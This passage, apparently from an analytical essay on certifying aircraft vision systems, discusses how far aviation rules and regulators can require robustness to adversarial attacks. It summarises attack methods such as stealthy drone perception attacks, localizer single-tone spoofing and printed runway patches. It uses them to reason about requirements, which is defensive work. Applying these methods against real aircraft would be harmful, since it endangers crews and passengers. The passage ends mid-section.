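Bruvik and colleagues add a safeguard that should help with inflated uncertainties. They calculate a "protection level", a limit that the pose error should exceed only with a specified small probability, even if the check has missed a fault. The system compares this with an "alert limit", the largest error the operation can tolerate. If the protection level is higher, the system declares itself unavailable and the crew use other instruments. For each part of the pose, the protection level is the smallest ℓ that satisfies

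**Σ P(H) × P(error > ℓ and no alarm, given H) ≤ I − U**

The sum runs over a fixed list of cases H, such as a fault in one particular corner. The total risk allowed is I, and U is the part of it set aside for rare combinations of faults that the system does not monitor.

The protection level depends on the list of cases. Bruvik and colleagues point out that it is infinite without assumptions about the possible faults, because some faults can shift the pose by any amount without changing the mismatch. An attack that moves every corner together is one such fault. If the applicant added it to the list, the chance of a large error without an alarm would be close to 1 for any displacement the attacker could achieve, so the inequality could hold only if the attack itself was rare enough. If the allowed risk were one in ten million approaches, the invented rate of successful attacks in the security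 calculation, also one in ten million, would use up all of it.

The applicant could get a finite protection level either by assuming a very low probability of attack, which it has no good way to measure, or by showing that an attacker can't move the corners beyond a certain distance. The latter is a worst-case robustness result for the network. So for this kind of attack, the shape check can't replace robustness unless the applicant also has an independent source of position.

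### When the attacker knows about the cross-check

Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2023), in *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, tested attacks designed to account for such a source. In their simulation, a drone with a downward-facing camera and satellite and inertial sensors followed a marker on a moving vehicle or landed on it. One anomaly detector compared sensor readings with values predicted from the drone's motion, and another used a neural network to recognise abnormal sequences. Both detectors had a false alarm rate of 1%.

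The attack started with a very small deviation. At each step, the attacker calculated how the deviation would grow under the drone's normal dynamics, then altered the sensor data to hide it. The attacker also redrew the camera image so that the marker appeared where it would have been without the deviation, which made the images and sensor data agree. For comparison, the researchers also altered the images alone in both tasks.

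| What the attacker altered | Deviation | Alarm rate, motion-based detector | Alarm rate, learned detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only, one task | 0.2 m | 1% | 5% |
| Images only, same task | 0.4 m | 79% | 42% |
| Images only, same task | 0.6 m or more | 100% | 100% |
| Images only, other task | 0.1 m | 17% | 17% |
| Images only, other task | 0.5 m | 81% | 67% |
| Images and sensor data, following | Up to 3 m | About 1% | About 1% |
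| Images and sensor data, landing | 1 m | About 1% | About 1% |

The results for attacks on images alone are the best evidence for leaving visual attacks out of equipment certification. Someone who lays a printed panel beside a runway controls only what the camera sees, and in the simulation the cross-check detected most such attacks before the drone had strayed a metre. An aircraft flies faster and needs wider alarm limits, so the distances won't carry over, but the principle of using a cross-check to detect image-only attacks should.

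Once the attacker also altered the sensor data, the detectors flagged the attack no more often than they raised false alarms. The attack had to start gently, because a starting deviation ten times larger raised the alarm rates to between 26% and 79%. An attacker with only the last two minutes of an approach might not have time to start that gently. The attacker in these tests could read and change the camera and sensor data during flight, which requires the kind of electronic access that aircraft security rules already cover. Someone outside the aircraft would have to combine a visual pattern with false radio signals and still stay within the normal drift of the inertial sensors.

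A more robust vision model would not have stopped the combined attack. The redrawn image clearly showed the marker in the wrong place, and the vision software, which used a conventional filter to find it, read the image correctly. Protecting the data links would have helped more.

### Safety nets and collision avoidance

For traffic detection, there is often nothing to check the camera's output against. If an attack hides an aircraft that carries no compatible equipment, that aircraft may not show up on any other sensor.

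A recent proposal for collision avoidance offers a stronger guarantee than a monitor, but for a different part of the system. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) study a way to compress the large tables used to keep aircraft apart. The tables give the correct advice for each combination of inputs, such as distance, bearing and time to closest approach. A neural network can store most of this in much less memory, but it makes some mistakes. Engineers run the network on every combination in the tables and save the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the system checks these saved corrections (the "safety net") first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

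The result always agrees with the original table at the points engineers have checked. In the system for horizontal manoeuvres, the networks were right for 99.65% of inputs, and together with the safety net they needed 4.76 mebibytes of memory. The vertical system needed about 223 mebibytes. The researchers say a table-only system would need at least 4,096 mebibytes. They claim that the exhaustive check also meets several EASA objectives, including LM-13 on robustness.

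They state several limits:

- The guarantee covers only the points in the table, and the system rounds any other input to the nearest point. The horizontal tables contain 41 bearings. If these are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can move an aircraft 10,000 feet away by almost 800 feet to one side.
- The researchers used simplified research systems. The horizontal one assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second.
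- The full collision-avoidance systems would have between about 30 and 20,000 times as many input combinations in each part, so their safety nets would be considerably larger.

The method needs a correct answer for every possible input, which is infeasible for camera images. Even an 8 by 16 pixel image, the size used in the simulated Cessna system described earlier, has about 10³⁰⁸ possible versions at 256 levels per pixel. A safety net placed after a camera-based traffic detector could check the final advice, but only by assuming that the detector's report was correct. If an attack made an aircraft on the left appear on the right, the safety net would return the correct advice for an aircraft on the right.

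### With a pilot and without one

A pilot is a very different kind of check, because a pattern that fools a network usually doesn't fool a person. In EASA's landing example, the system works only in daylight and clear weather, so the pilot can always compare the display with the real runway. On a standard 3-degree approach, an aircraft 60 metres above the runway is about 1,150 metres from touchdown. A light aeroplane at 70 knots covers that distance in about 32 seconds and an airliner at 140 knots in about 16, which gives the pilot some time to notice an 18-metre displacement and correct it or climb away.

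The first approvals rely on this protection. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how the FAA and Collins Aerospace agreed on a way to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The network was chosen as a trial partly because the pilot is always in the loop. But a pilot has much more time to consider a bad altitude recommendation than a wrong position just before landing.

People are also a less reliable check on a system they find hard to interpret. The surveillance system that Sridhar and colleagues assessed scored 52 out of 100 for usability, partly because users struggled to interpret its decisions in complex, fast-changing situations. An applicant who relies on pilots to catch attacks should therefore measure how often they do, including pilots who have seen the display give correct guidance many times.

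Most of these protections weaken or disappear when no pilot is on board.

| Protection | Pilot on board, clear weather | Remote pilot | No human supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the runway | Direct view | Camera view, while the data link works | None |
| Satellite and inertial comparison | Available if fitted | Available if fitted | Available if fitted |
| Landing without the vision system | By eye | Possible with a good camera link | Only with another automatic system |

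A monitor can also become a weakness. Each time it rejects an estimate, an aircraft with no other way to land has to climb away and use its limited fuel to try again or go elsewhere. An attacker who can't produce believable false guidance could still prevent landings by triggering the monitor repeatedly. To counter this, the designer would need a second way to land or a vision model that keeps working despite the attack.

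According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary, the FAA's roadmap recommends gaining early experience with AI in lower-risk settings such as experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. It may be reasonable to accept an unprotected detector on a small drone over empty land, because a crash would probably hurt nobody. That reasoning depends on a crash doing little harm, so it does not extend to a pilotless aircraft that carries passengers or flies over a city.

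## Whether aviation already certifies equipment against hostile acts

Supporters and opponents of a worst-case requirement can both cite existing rules. Airliners must have cockpit doors that withstand an impact of a specified energy, but they also carry radio receivers that accept forged signals. This may be because regulators set a requirement when engineers can express the threat as a physical quantity and measure it at the aircraft.

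### The cockpit door

Section 25.795 of the US airworthiness rules for large aeroplanes deals directly with hostile acts. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress told the FAA to require stronger cockpit doors and to skip the usual public consultation. The FAA's *Security Considerations in the Design of the Flightdeck on Transport Category Airplanes* (2002) followed within two months. The FAA could act quickly because specialists from industry and several governments had been working on security in aircraft design since 1999, starting from international standards.

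| Threat | Limit | Where the limit came from |
|---|---|---|
| Kicking or ramming the door | Impacts of 300 joules | The top level of a 1976 law-enforcement standard for doors, 200 joules, raised by half |
| Pulling on the handle | 250 pounds of force (1,113 newtons) | Chosen to be comparable with the impact limit |
| Bullets and grenade fragments | Level IIIA of a US body armour standard | The FAA's judgement that this covers the most powerful handgun rounds likely on civil aircraft |

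The evidence behind the 300 joules was modest. The 1976 standard mainly concerned the doors of homes and small businesses, and the FAA raised the standard's top level after deciding with industry that a higher one was "necessary and achievable". The limit therefore reflected what manufacturers could build as well as what an attacker could do.

The FAA's *Flightdeck Intrusion Resistance* (2008) describes an accepted test. Engineers swing a steel ram of at least 45 kilograms into the door from a height of 68 centimetres, which gives

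**energy = mass × gravity × height = 45 × 9.81 × 0.68 ≈ 300 joules**

Testers strike the panel, the area near the bolt and the area near the hinge twice each, then pull the handle for three seconds or until it comes off. The door fails if any of this forces it open, or if a person could then get through easily.

The door test is a kind of worst-case test, because the engineers aim at the panel's most critical point. But a door has only a few weak points, and if it survives 300 joules at the weakest, it should also survive a gentler blow there. A neural network is not limited to a few weak points, and it may withstand one alteration to an image but fail under a smaller one.

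The limit also excludes some attacks. The FAA expected the door only to deter and delay an intruder until others could act, not to stop somebody with extraordinary means or plenty of time. The FAA's *AC 25.795-2A* (2008) likewise exempts parts of the cockpit boundary that a bullet could reach only by ricochet. A perturbation bound would similarly separate the attacks that a vision system has to withstand from those that somebody else has to prevent.

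### Bombs of unstated size

A second FAA rule, in the Federal Register (2008), extended section 25.795 to explosive and incendiary devices. Work on such protections sped up after a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, killing 270 people. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopted design standards in 1997, and the FAA added most of them to US regulations through the 2008 rule.

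ICAO placed these standards in Annex 8 of the civil aviation convention, which covers airworthiness, whereas RTCA refers readers to Annex 17, which covers security, for physical attacks. The bomb rule therefore undermines the argument that physical attacks are by nature a matter for airports and police.

The rule specifies effects that the cargo compartment's fire suppression system must survive, but gives no figure for the size of the bomb. These effects include the impact of a half-inch aluminium sphere at 430 feet per second (131 metres per second) and, for larger components, a pressure of 15 pounds per square inch. The system must also tolerate being pushed six inches out of place. The FAA said it wanted this displacement criterion to work without extensive analysis or "knowledge of a particular device".

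Pilots' representatives objected that bomb fragments travel much faster than the sphere. The FAA kept the sphere's speed unchanged, replying that the sphere represents pieces of surrounding objects that break up in the blast. For security reasons, it could not publish much of the supporting work. An applicant may therefore have to meet a numerical limit against a hostile act without seeing all the evidence for it.

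Other parts of the rule do not specify the size of the attack. The manufacturer must designate a "least risk bomb location", where the crew can put a device found in flight to minimize damage to critical structures and systems if it explodes. It must also separate redundant flight-critical systems, where practicable, by a distance that need not exceed 5.05 feet. Both measures reduce the consequences of an attack without guaranteeing that the aircraft will survive every bomb. For a vision system, the closest equivalent is an independent source of position, so that one successful attack does not remove all guidance.

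### Whether the FAA waited for a risk analysis

Boeing and the Air Transport Association asked the FAA to withdraw or defer the bomb rule. They wanted a formal risk analysis to compare the rule with other security measures, which it might duplicate. The FAA and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) refused. The analysis tool the two commenters proposed was still under development, and the FAA argued that always waiting for the next best tool would prevent any improvement.

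This is a useful precedent for anyone who wants a fixed robustness requirement before engineers can estimate the probability of an attack. But the FAA had more than fifty years of attacks on aircraft and partly classified intelligence to draw on, and nobody has a comparable record for visual attacks on aircraft.

The FAA also justified the rule economically without relying on how many bombings it would prevent. It estimated total costs of $1.4 billion and benefits of $2.7 billion, and found that the operational benefits alone justified the costs. A robustness requirement could be justified in a similar way only if it also improved ordinary performance. That benefit is far from certain, because training on attack images made photograph classifiers worse in fog.

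The same rulemaking also supports leaving some protection to others. Pilots' groups wanted reinforced cockpit boundaries on all cargo aircraft, including those that operating rules allow to fly without a cockpit door. The FAA and TSA concluded that a suitable programme for screening who can board is as effective as a physical barrier used without rigorous screening. By that reasoning, an operator that used only well-guarded airports might need less protection in the camera system. But screening at the aircraft's steps is much easier to confirm than control over every field and roof the camera can see on the approach.

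### Strong radio fields

Section 25.1317 sets much more detailed limits, but they do not describe an attack. The FAA's *High-Intensity Radiated Fields (HIRF) Protection for Aircraft Electrical and Electronic Systems* (2007) covers energy from radar, radio, television and other transmitters, which can disturb an aircraft's electronics.

The FAA worked with an advisory group on electromagnetic effects and considered recommendations from an RTCA committee. A 1998 report from the US Naval Air Warfare Center documents how engineers developed the field strengths. The FAA cited accidents and incidents, the growing number and power of transmitters, and composite materials that shield electronics less well than metal does.

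Environment I covers the range of fields that an aircraft could encounter during its operational life. Environment II estimates the fields it is more likely to encounter above an airport. The rule sets a limit for every frequency from 10 kilohertz to 40 gigahertz, and the table shows some of the bands.

| Frequency | Environment I, peak (volts per metre) | Environment I, average | Environment II, peak | Environment II, average |
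|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100–200 MHz | 100 | 100 | 30 | 10 |
| 1–2 GHz | 2,000 | 200 | 1,300 | 160 |
| 2–4 GHz | 3,000 | 200 | 3,000 | 120 |
| 8–12 GHz | 3,000 | 300 | 1,230 | 230 |

If losing a function would prevent continued safe flight and landing, the function must keep working during and after exposure to Environment I. The system must normally also recover by itself, and Environment II must not adversely affect it. Engineers can test less critical systems in a laboratory by feeding radio-frequency current into the equipment's wiring and exposing the equipment to radio fields. At most of the higher frequencies, the standard test uses 150 volts per metre if a failure would significantly reduce the aircraft's or crew's capability, and 5 volts per metre if the reduction would be smaller. The FAA's *The Certification of Aircraft Electrical and Electronic Systems* (2024) gives current guidance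 on showing compliance, and EASA's *AMC 20-158 Aircraft Electrical and Electronic System High-Intensity Radiated Fields (HIRF) Protection* covers the matching European rules.

The size of the disturbance thus rises with the severity of the failure. EASA's objectives for learned components lack this feature.

Even here, the limit for aeroplanes is below the worst that engineers could imagine. *High Intensity Radiated Fields (HIRF), Part 3*, published by In Compliance Magazine, describes a "severe" environment for fixed-wing aircraft, which allows for an exceptionally close approach to a transmitter, but the FAA's guidance does not use it. The FAA does require protection against worst-case estimates for helicopters flying by visual rules, which can pass closer to transmitters.

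The FAA also took decades to issue the rule. Manufacturers first proposed civil aircraft with flight-critical electronic controls in the late 1970s, and the FAA set special conditions for individual projects until it issued a general rule in 2007. EASA has begun the same way with learned components, through its 2022 special condition.

Section 25.1317 is a weak precedent for protection against attackers, because its limits come from transmitters that operate for ordinary reasons and that nobody tunes to find an aircraft's most sensitive frequency. It is useful instead as a model of how to write a limit, because regulators turned a varied and changing environment into a table that every applicant uses.

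### Signals that a receiver can't authenticate

The instrument landing system guides an aircraft to the runway by radio. A transmitter called the localizer provides sideways guidance by sending two overlapping signals. According to *On Perception and Reality in Wireless Air Traffic Communications Security* (2016), the aircraft keeps to the path where both are equally loud. *Evaluating the Security of Aircraft Systems* (2022) mentions two published attacks on the system. In an overshadow attack, the attacker transmits a complete false signal that overpowers the real one. A single-tone attack upsets the balance by adding to only one of the two signals.

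The second attack might need little power, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose both signals reach an aircraft on the centreline at strength 1, and the attacker adds a signal of strength 0.2 exactly in step with one of them. The receiver compares 1.2 with 1 and reports that the aircraft is off to one side. Since power varies with the square of strength, the attacker's signal arrives with 0.2², or 4%, of the power of the signal it is added to.

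Satellite navigation has a similar weakness. An attacker can use a portable device to imitate the satellites' signals and make a receiver calculate a false position. This is much harder for a crew to detect than jamming, which removes the signal. ADS-B equipment broadcasts an aircraft's position to controllers and other aircraft in unauthenticated messages, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can report an aircraft that isn't there.

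Aircraft carry approved equipment for landing guidance, collision avoidance and ground proximity warning. In *Safety vs. Security*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2019) write that these systems are vulnerable because many aircraft radio systems lack security mechanisms, and that affordable software-defined radios now let a wide range of attackers interfere with them. They had 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 fly simulated attacks on all three systems. All the pilots found the scenarios useful, and 28 thought that simulator training for such attacks could be valuable. These opinions support responding through crew training, but they do not show how much the training would help in a real attack.

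Crews already have some protection because they compare several sources of navigation, so an attacker may have to deceive more than one at once. An attack on the landing system also has to come from near the aircraft, which puts the attacker at risk of being detected. That risk is lower for someone who lays a printed panel beside a runway, because they can leave before the aircraft arrives.

For equipment, regulators have turned to security risk assessments rather than a limit on forged signals. Under the FAA's 2024 proposal for large aeroplanes, which was still not final in June 2026, each applicant would decide, with the FAA's agreement, how convincing a forged signal the receiver must be able to reject.

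### Testing the explanation

If measurability explains the difference, rules with a numerical limit should cover threats that engineers can measure, and threats without a limit should have no requirement, but the cases only partly fit this pattern.

| Threat | Numerical limit on the threat? | What the manufacturer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A person forcing the door | Yes | Show that the door resists the blows and the pull |
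| Bomb damage to cargo fire suppression | Yes | Show that the system survives the stated effects |
| A bomb found in flight | No | Provide a least risk location |
| Ordinary strong radio fields | Yes | Keep functions working at the stated levels |
| Unauthorised electronic interaction, under EASA's rules | No | Assess the risk and add protection where needed |
| Chemical or biological attack | No | Nothing specific under section 25.795 |

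Regulators can set a requirement without measuring the threat, as the bomb location requirement and EASA's security rules show. EASA gave Rolls-Royce no numerical threshold of its own for security risk but still required an assessment of that risk for certification.

The FAA does not necessarily require protection against a hazard just because it can be measured. Its 2008 rule requires protection for passengers against smoke with stated initial concentrations of carbon monoxide (0.59%) and carbon dioxide (1.23%), so engineers could presumably write a limit for a poisonous gas as well. A pilots' association asked the FAA to cover chemical and biological hazards, but the FAA declined because those hazards raised different issues and went beyond the scope of the rule.

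A numerical limit seems to need a quantity that rises with the harm, not just one that engineers can measure. Engineers can measure a radio signal's strength very accurately, and Environment I already has a limit of 100 volts per metre at the frequencies the localizer uses, 108 to 112 MHz. But that limit gives no protection against a forged signal, which misleads the receiver at the strength of an ordinary one. A blow to a door becomes more dangerous as its energy increases, whereas the danger of a forged signal lies mostly in its content.

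The explanation fits better when narrowed to the claim that measurability affects what kind of requirement regulators write. They can set a pass mark if there is a suitable quantity to measure, and otherwise can still ask for a protective feature or a risk assessment.

Politics may explain why these rules exist. In 2008 the FAA had no plans to require a secondary barrier, which protects the cockpit while the door is open. Congress ordered one in 2018, and the FAA's *Installation and Operation of Flightdeck Installed Physical Secondary Barriers* (2023) carried out the order. The threat had not become easier to measure in that time. The original door rule also followed a disaster and an act of Congress, so the fact that a kick's energy can be measured may explain the rule's form better than its existence.

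The cases also differ in who can fix the weakness. A manufacturer can strengthen a door itself, but authenticating a navigation signal requires changes to transmitters or satellites it does not own. A vision system is like the door in this respect, because the manufacturer can retrain the detector or add a monitor without anyone else's cooperation.

It would count against even the narrower explanation if a rule set a numerical minimum for rejecting forged signals, such as the share a receiver must detect, or if regulators had an agreed measure of how dangerous a forgery is and still chose not to set a limit. There are also few cases, and the FAA wrote most of the rules, so these cases cannot show why regulators in general act as they do.

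Altered runway markings pose the same main difficulty as the forged signal. An engineer can measure a panel's size and brightness at the camera, but two panels that match in both can affect a network very differently.

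## Whether a perturbation bound can be stated in operational terms

A requirement could cover every pattern that fits on a panel of a given size, so the regulator wouldn't have to measure how misleading each pattern is. The cockpit door rule similarly fixes the energy of a blow and has testers aim at weak points. The regulator would still have to decide how large the panel may be, where it may lie and how much error in the guidance is acceptable. Most research on adversarial examples instead uses a limit on pixel values, which is hard to relate to anything a pilot or an airport inspector could measure.

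### The limit that researchers use

Researchers write the altered image as x′ = x + δ, where δ is a list of the changes to all n pixel values. They limit the size of δ with a norm, a rule that turns the whole list into one number. The usual norms have the form

**‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)**

and differ in the choice of p. The table applies four measures to two alterations of a colour tile of 512 by 512 pixels, which has 786,432 values. (L0 isn't strictly a norm, and L∞ is what the formula approaches as p grows.)

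| Measure | What it gives | Changing one value by 80 steps | Changing every value by 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of values that change | 1 | 786,432 |
| L1 | Sum of all the changes | 80 | About 6.3 million |
| L2 | Length of the alteration | 80 | About 7,100 |
| L∞ | Largest change to any value | 80 | 8 |

Which attacks count as small depends on the choice of norm. Changing the single value is ten times larger than changing every value under L∞, but changing every value is about 89 times larger under L2.

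The L∞ limit is the most popular perturbation bound. It is often set at ε = 8/255, which allows each pixel value to change by up to 8 steps on the 256-level scale, or 3.1% of the brightness range.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, reviewed work on defences and found that nearly all of it let the attacker add any perturbation δ to an ordinary image, provided its norm was at most ε. The limit is usually meant to keep a person from noticing the change, but norms measure visibility poorly. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, yet it is a large change in any norm. If a white runway marking has a pixel value of 200 and the asphalt beside it 80, the shift changes pixels along the marking's edge by 120 steps, 15 times the 8-step limit.

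Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make a change that nobody could notice, and found no compelling example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Similarly, a panel near a runway can be visible as long as it looks harmless to the people who might remove it.

A pixel limit suits digital attacks better than physical ones, but even a digital attacker has no reason to stop at 8 steps, since changing a pixel's value by 100 steps takes no more effort.

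### Ordinary haze

In the standard model of haze, an object's contrast with its background falls with distance d as

**contrast at distance d = contrast close up × e^(−3d/V)**

where V is the visibility, roughly the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left. With a visibility of 5 km, a runway marking 1 km away keeps e^(−0.6), or 55%, of its contrast and loses 45%.

The loss of 45% is a share of the contrast, whereas the 3.1% allowed by the pixel limit is a share of the whole brightness range, so it helps to convert both into steps. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, model haze by moving every pixel value part of the way towards the colour of the haze:

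**new value = (1 − t) × old value + t × haze value**

Here t is the share of contrast lost. If t is 45% and the haze is as bright as the marking, the marking stays at 200 and the asphalt rises from 80 to 134, a change of 54 steps, which is nearly seven times the limit. Visibility would have to be at least 43 km to keep the change within 8 steps. A proof that a detector withstands every 8-step change would therefore cover almost no haze.

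Raising the limit to 54 steps would include this haze, but an attacker can erase contrast of up to twice the limit, which would leave only 12 of the 120 steps between the marking and the asphalt. The larger limit would also include many more patterns that no weather produces, such as a fine chequerboard in which every other pixel is brighter.

Paterson and colleagues' results show that a pixel limit can also favour the network that tolerates less haze. They compared small networks that read speed-limit signs. On one image, the smallest harmful change in pixel values was 0.002 for one network and 0.006 for another, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the second network failed at a haze level of 0.525, while the first did not fail until 0.623. For an object 1 km away, those levels correspond to visibilities of about 4.0 km and 3.1 km.

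They assume uniform haze, which suits a road sign better than a runway. If the near end of a 3 km runway is 1 km away and the visibility is 5 km, the near end loses 45% of its contrast and the far end loses 91%. An engineer can allow for this by fixing the visibility, V, and calculating t from the distance to each part of the scene. The requirement would then specify visibility in kilometres, which airports already report.

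### A marking seen from the approach

Take a camera 4,096 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, and a marking 2 m wide and 20 m long at the point the aircraft is aiming for. The camera's focal length, measured in pixels, is

**f = (4,096 / 2) / tan 30° ≈ 3,547**

At distance d, the marking is f × 2/d pixels wide. On a 3-degree approach the camera sees the ground at a shallow angle, so the marking is only about f × 20 × sin 3°/d pixels long. The table also gives results for a camera 1,024 pixels wide with the same field of view, which matches the images in *LARD 2.0*.

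| Camera width | Distance | Marking in the image | Ground that 100 pixels cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 pixels | 1,000 m | 7 by 4 pixels | 152 m² |
| 4,096 pixels | 300 m | 24 by 12 pixels | 14 m² |
| 1,024 pixels | 1,000 m | 2 by 1 pixels | 2,430 m² |
| 1,024 pixels | 300 m | 6 by 3 pixels | 219 m² |

The size of the object that a pixel limit covers depends on the distance and the camera. Suppose a regulator let an attacker alter any 100 pixels. With the wider camera, a sheet the size of this marking would be within the limit at 1,000 m but well outside it at 300 m. Fitting a sharper camera would shrink the sheet that the requirement covers, even though attackers could still lay the larger one. A limit in metres describes a fixed object on the ground, and engineers can convert it into pixels for each frame.

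The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a research report for EASA, suggests a way to organise the alternatives. It distinguishes changes to pixels, the domain, objects, the scene and the whole scenario, and notes that these may be linked to the operational design domain (ODD). Haze would count as a change to the domain, and a sheet beside the runway as a change to an object.

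### Camera noise

A regulator could keep a limit on pixel changes but base it on measurements of the camera. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) explains that sensor noise is the easiest kind of perturbation to deal with because engineers can study a camera's characteristics, monitor its quality and remove some of the noise. They have much less control over weather, light and scenery, which can combine in practically endless ways.

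But a measured noise level doesn't translate directly into a worst-case limit. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 steps. It would then change about a third of the values in an ordinary picture by more than a 2-step limit allows. In a tile with 786,432 values, the largest change is typically about 10 steps. A limit of 10 steps would cover nearly all of the noise, but it would also let an attacker change every value by 10 steps, while noise typically changes only the most extreme value that much.

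A regulator could easily defend the 2-step measurement as the level for a random noise test, but would struggle to defend either figure as a limit on attacks. An attacker who lays a panel on the ground has no control over sensor noise, and one with access to the electronics isn't restricted to the camera's noise level.

### Weather, light and camera angle

Engineers can describe a disturbance with a few parameters, such as visibility, brightness or the camera's roll angle, instead of treating each pixel separately. They then look for the worst combination of values within stated ranges. Several aviation studies have done this, but their reasons for choosing those ranges are very different.

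Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, worked on a runway detector at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. Elboher and colleagues, from the Hebrew University and Airbus, studied a network that identifies aircraft, vehicles and people during taxiing. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) examines a complete pipeline that estimates the aircraft's position from the runway's corners.

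| Study | Largest alterations considered | Basis for the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Noise 0.002, brightness 0.02, contrast 0.1 | Changes that experts consider plausible |
| Elboher and colleagues | Noise 0.2, brightness 0.5, contrast 0.9 | Round numbers at regular intervals |
| Theau and Ducoffe | Camera roll of 2 to 30 degrees, combined with contrast changes | Flight dynamics, for the roll angles |

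A regulator would find it hard to defend either of the two noise limits from 2024, which differ by a factor of 100 although both studies involved Airbus. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in both studies, the limits are about half a step and 51 steps on the 256-level scale. Cohen and colleagues' limit, the lower one, is smaller than the smallest change a 256-level camera can record, though resizing the picture afterwards can produce smaller changes. At 51 steps, an attacker could erase most of the contrast between the marking and the asphalt in the haze example.

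The roll angles have a much better basis. Theau and Ducoffe reject pixel noise as too abstract. They associate roll of up to 5 degrees with ordinary crosswinds and light turbulence, 10 to 15 degrees with heavy turbulence or tight manoeuvres, and 20 to 30 degrees with extreme conditions. Airliners rarely bank more than 30 degrees in normal operation. *LARD 2.0* also defines its ODD in metres and degrees, covering approaches from 6,000 m to 280 m before the runway threshold, with up to 30 degrees of roll at the far end but only 10 degrees in the last 2,500 m. Theau and Ducoffe added rotation to pictures from that dataset that already included some roll, so the total roll in some of their tests could fall outside its ODD.

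A requirement also needs a limit on the output, and here the same studies are less convincing. Theau and Ducoffe count a position as safe if its errors in all three directions add up to no more than 1,000 m. No crew could land with a sideways error of that size. A much stricter limit would have been impractical, though, because the median error was about 201 m before the pictures were rotated, so half of them would already have failed any limit below that.

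Cohen and colleagues judge the detector by how well its box around the runway overlaps the correct box. They divide the area the boxes share by the total area they cover and require at least 0.5. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width scores exactly 0.5. If the near end of a 45-metre runway fills the width of the box, this shift is 15 m. The box only marks where the next stage should look, so the shift doesn't translate directly into a guidance error. Cohen and colleagues leave open how far from the runway the detector should be stable, and with what threshold.

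Some parameters are also harder to model than others. Rolling the camera about its own axis only rotates the image, but moving the camera changes the perspective. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) write in *NNLander-VeriF* that a central challenge in verifying vision-based landing is the lack of mathematical models linking the aircraft's position to the camera image. Theau and Ducoffe exclude image shifts from their method because a shift could make the software switch to a different detected object, which would make the position estimate jump.

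A regulator could use weather records and flight data to justify ranges for visibility, light and roll. A requirement based on those ranges would cover the worst conditions the ODD allows, but it would leave out nearly every pattern an attacker might design. It would therefore be better suited to showing safety in ordinary operation than resistance to attack.

### A probability of failure

A requirement could also limit how often the detector fails, without addressing the worst-case input. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) estimated this failure rate for a runway detector in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, working with Xwing, a company developing an autonomous cargo aircraft. They described each approach by its glide slope, usually close to 3 degrees, and its distance from the runway. A flight simulator rendered the runway, and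 they counted a failure when the detector missed it.

Moss and colleagues' method concentrates on combinations of operating conditions that are likely to cause failures, then corrects for how often those combinations should occur. It found 571 failures in 999 simulated images, whereas random sampling would have found about 6. After the correction, the estimated probability of failure was 5.8 in 1,000. Moss and colleagues say the method is supplementing an FAA certification process, so a probability of failure over stated operating conditions already has some practical use in certification.

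The estimate depends heavily on those conditions. Suppose that a detector fails only when the glide slope is below 2 degrees. If glide slopes average 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5, this happens on 2.3% of approaches. With a standard deviation of 0.4, it happens on 0.6%. By assuming the smaller standard deviation, the applicant could cut the reported failure rate by almost three-quarters without improving the detector. Flight records could support the choice of distribution, as Moss and colleagues suggest, and a regulator could check the choice against them.

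The distribution is much less useful when there is an attacker, because the simulated approaches don't contain misleading panels. To add them, the applicant would have to choose their patterns and, without any records, how often they appear.

### An object of limited size

Research on physical patches comes closer to what a person could do near a runway. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) reviews work on patterns that survive being printed, placed and photographed again. One of the earlier attacks it describes puts a patch in the background of an aerial picture and balances the patch's effect against its area. Since attackers already consider area, a regulator could state the bound as a maximum patch area.

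The limit would apply to the sheet on the ground, but the sheet's effect also depends on the camera. The same review describes research in which differences in how cameras process images strongly affected whether an attack worked. An applicant would have to test the camera and processing software that the aircraft will use, and repeat at least some of the tests after changing either.

A limit on area would also miss attacks that don't use a sheet. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) cites attacks that use laser beams, coloured film and raindrops. A laser source a few centimetres across can affect much of the picture. To cover these attacks, a bound would have to limit other quantities, such as the brightness of light reaching the lens.

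A regulator could base the area of the perturbation on the attacker's resources. Gilmer and colleagues recommend specifying an attacker's goals, knowledge and possible actions, and considering how easy an attack is compared with its alternatives. The security risk assessment already covers similar questions. The answers apply to many kinds of attack, including ones without a printed pattern, but they don't specify which images a test engineer should use.

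Some resources convert easily into a physical limit. If printed sheeting weighs half a kilogram per square metre, a person carrying 20 kg can lay 40 m², the area of the marking in the geometry example. Two people with a van could lay far more. Someone would still have to decide which attacker the aircraft should withstand, but others could at least challenge the reasoning behind the resulting area.

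The attacker's knowledge is harder to quantify. Giving the test team full access to the network, as in the earlier security example, avoids having to predict what will leak during the aircraft's service life.

### A sample requirement

Putting the pieces together gives a requirement like this:

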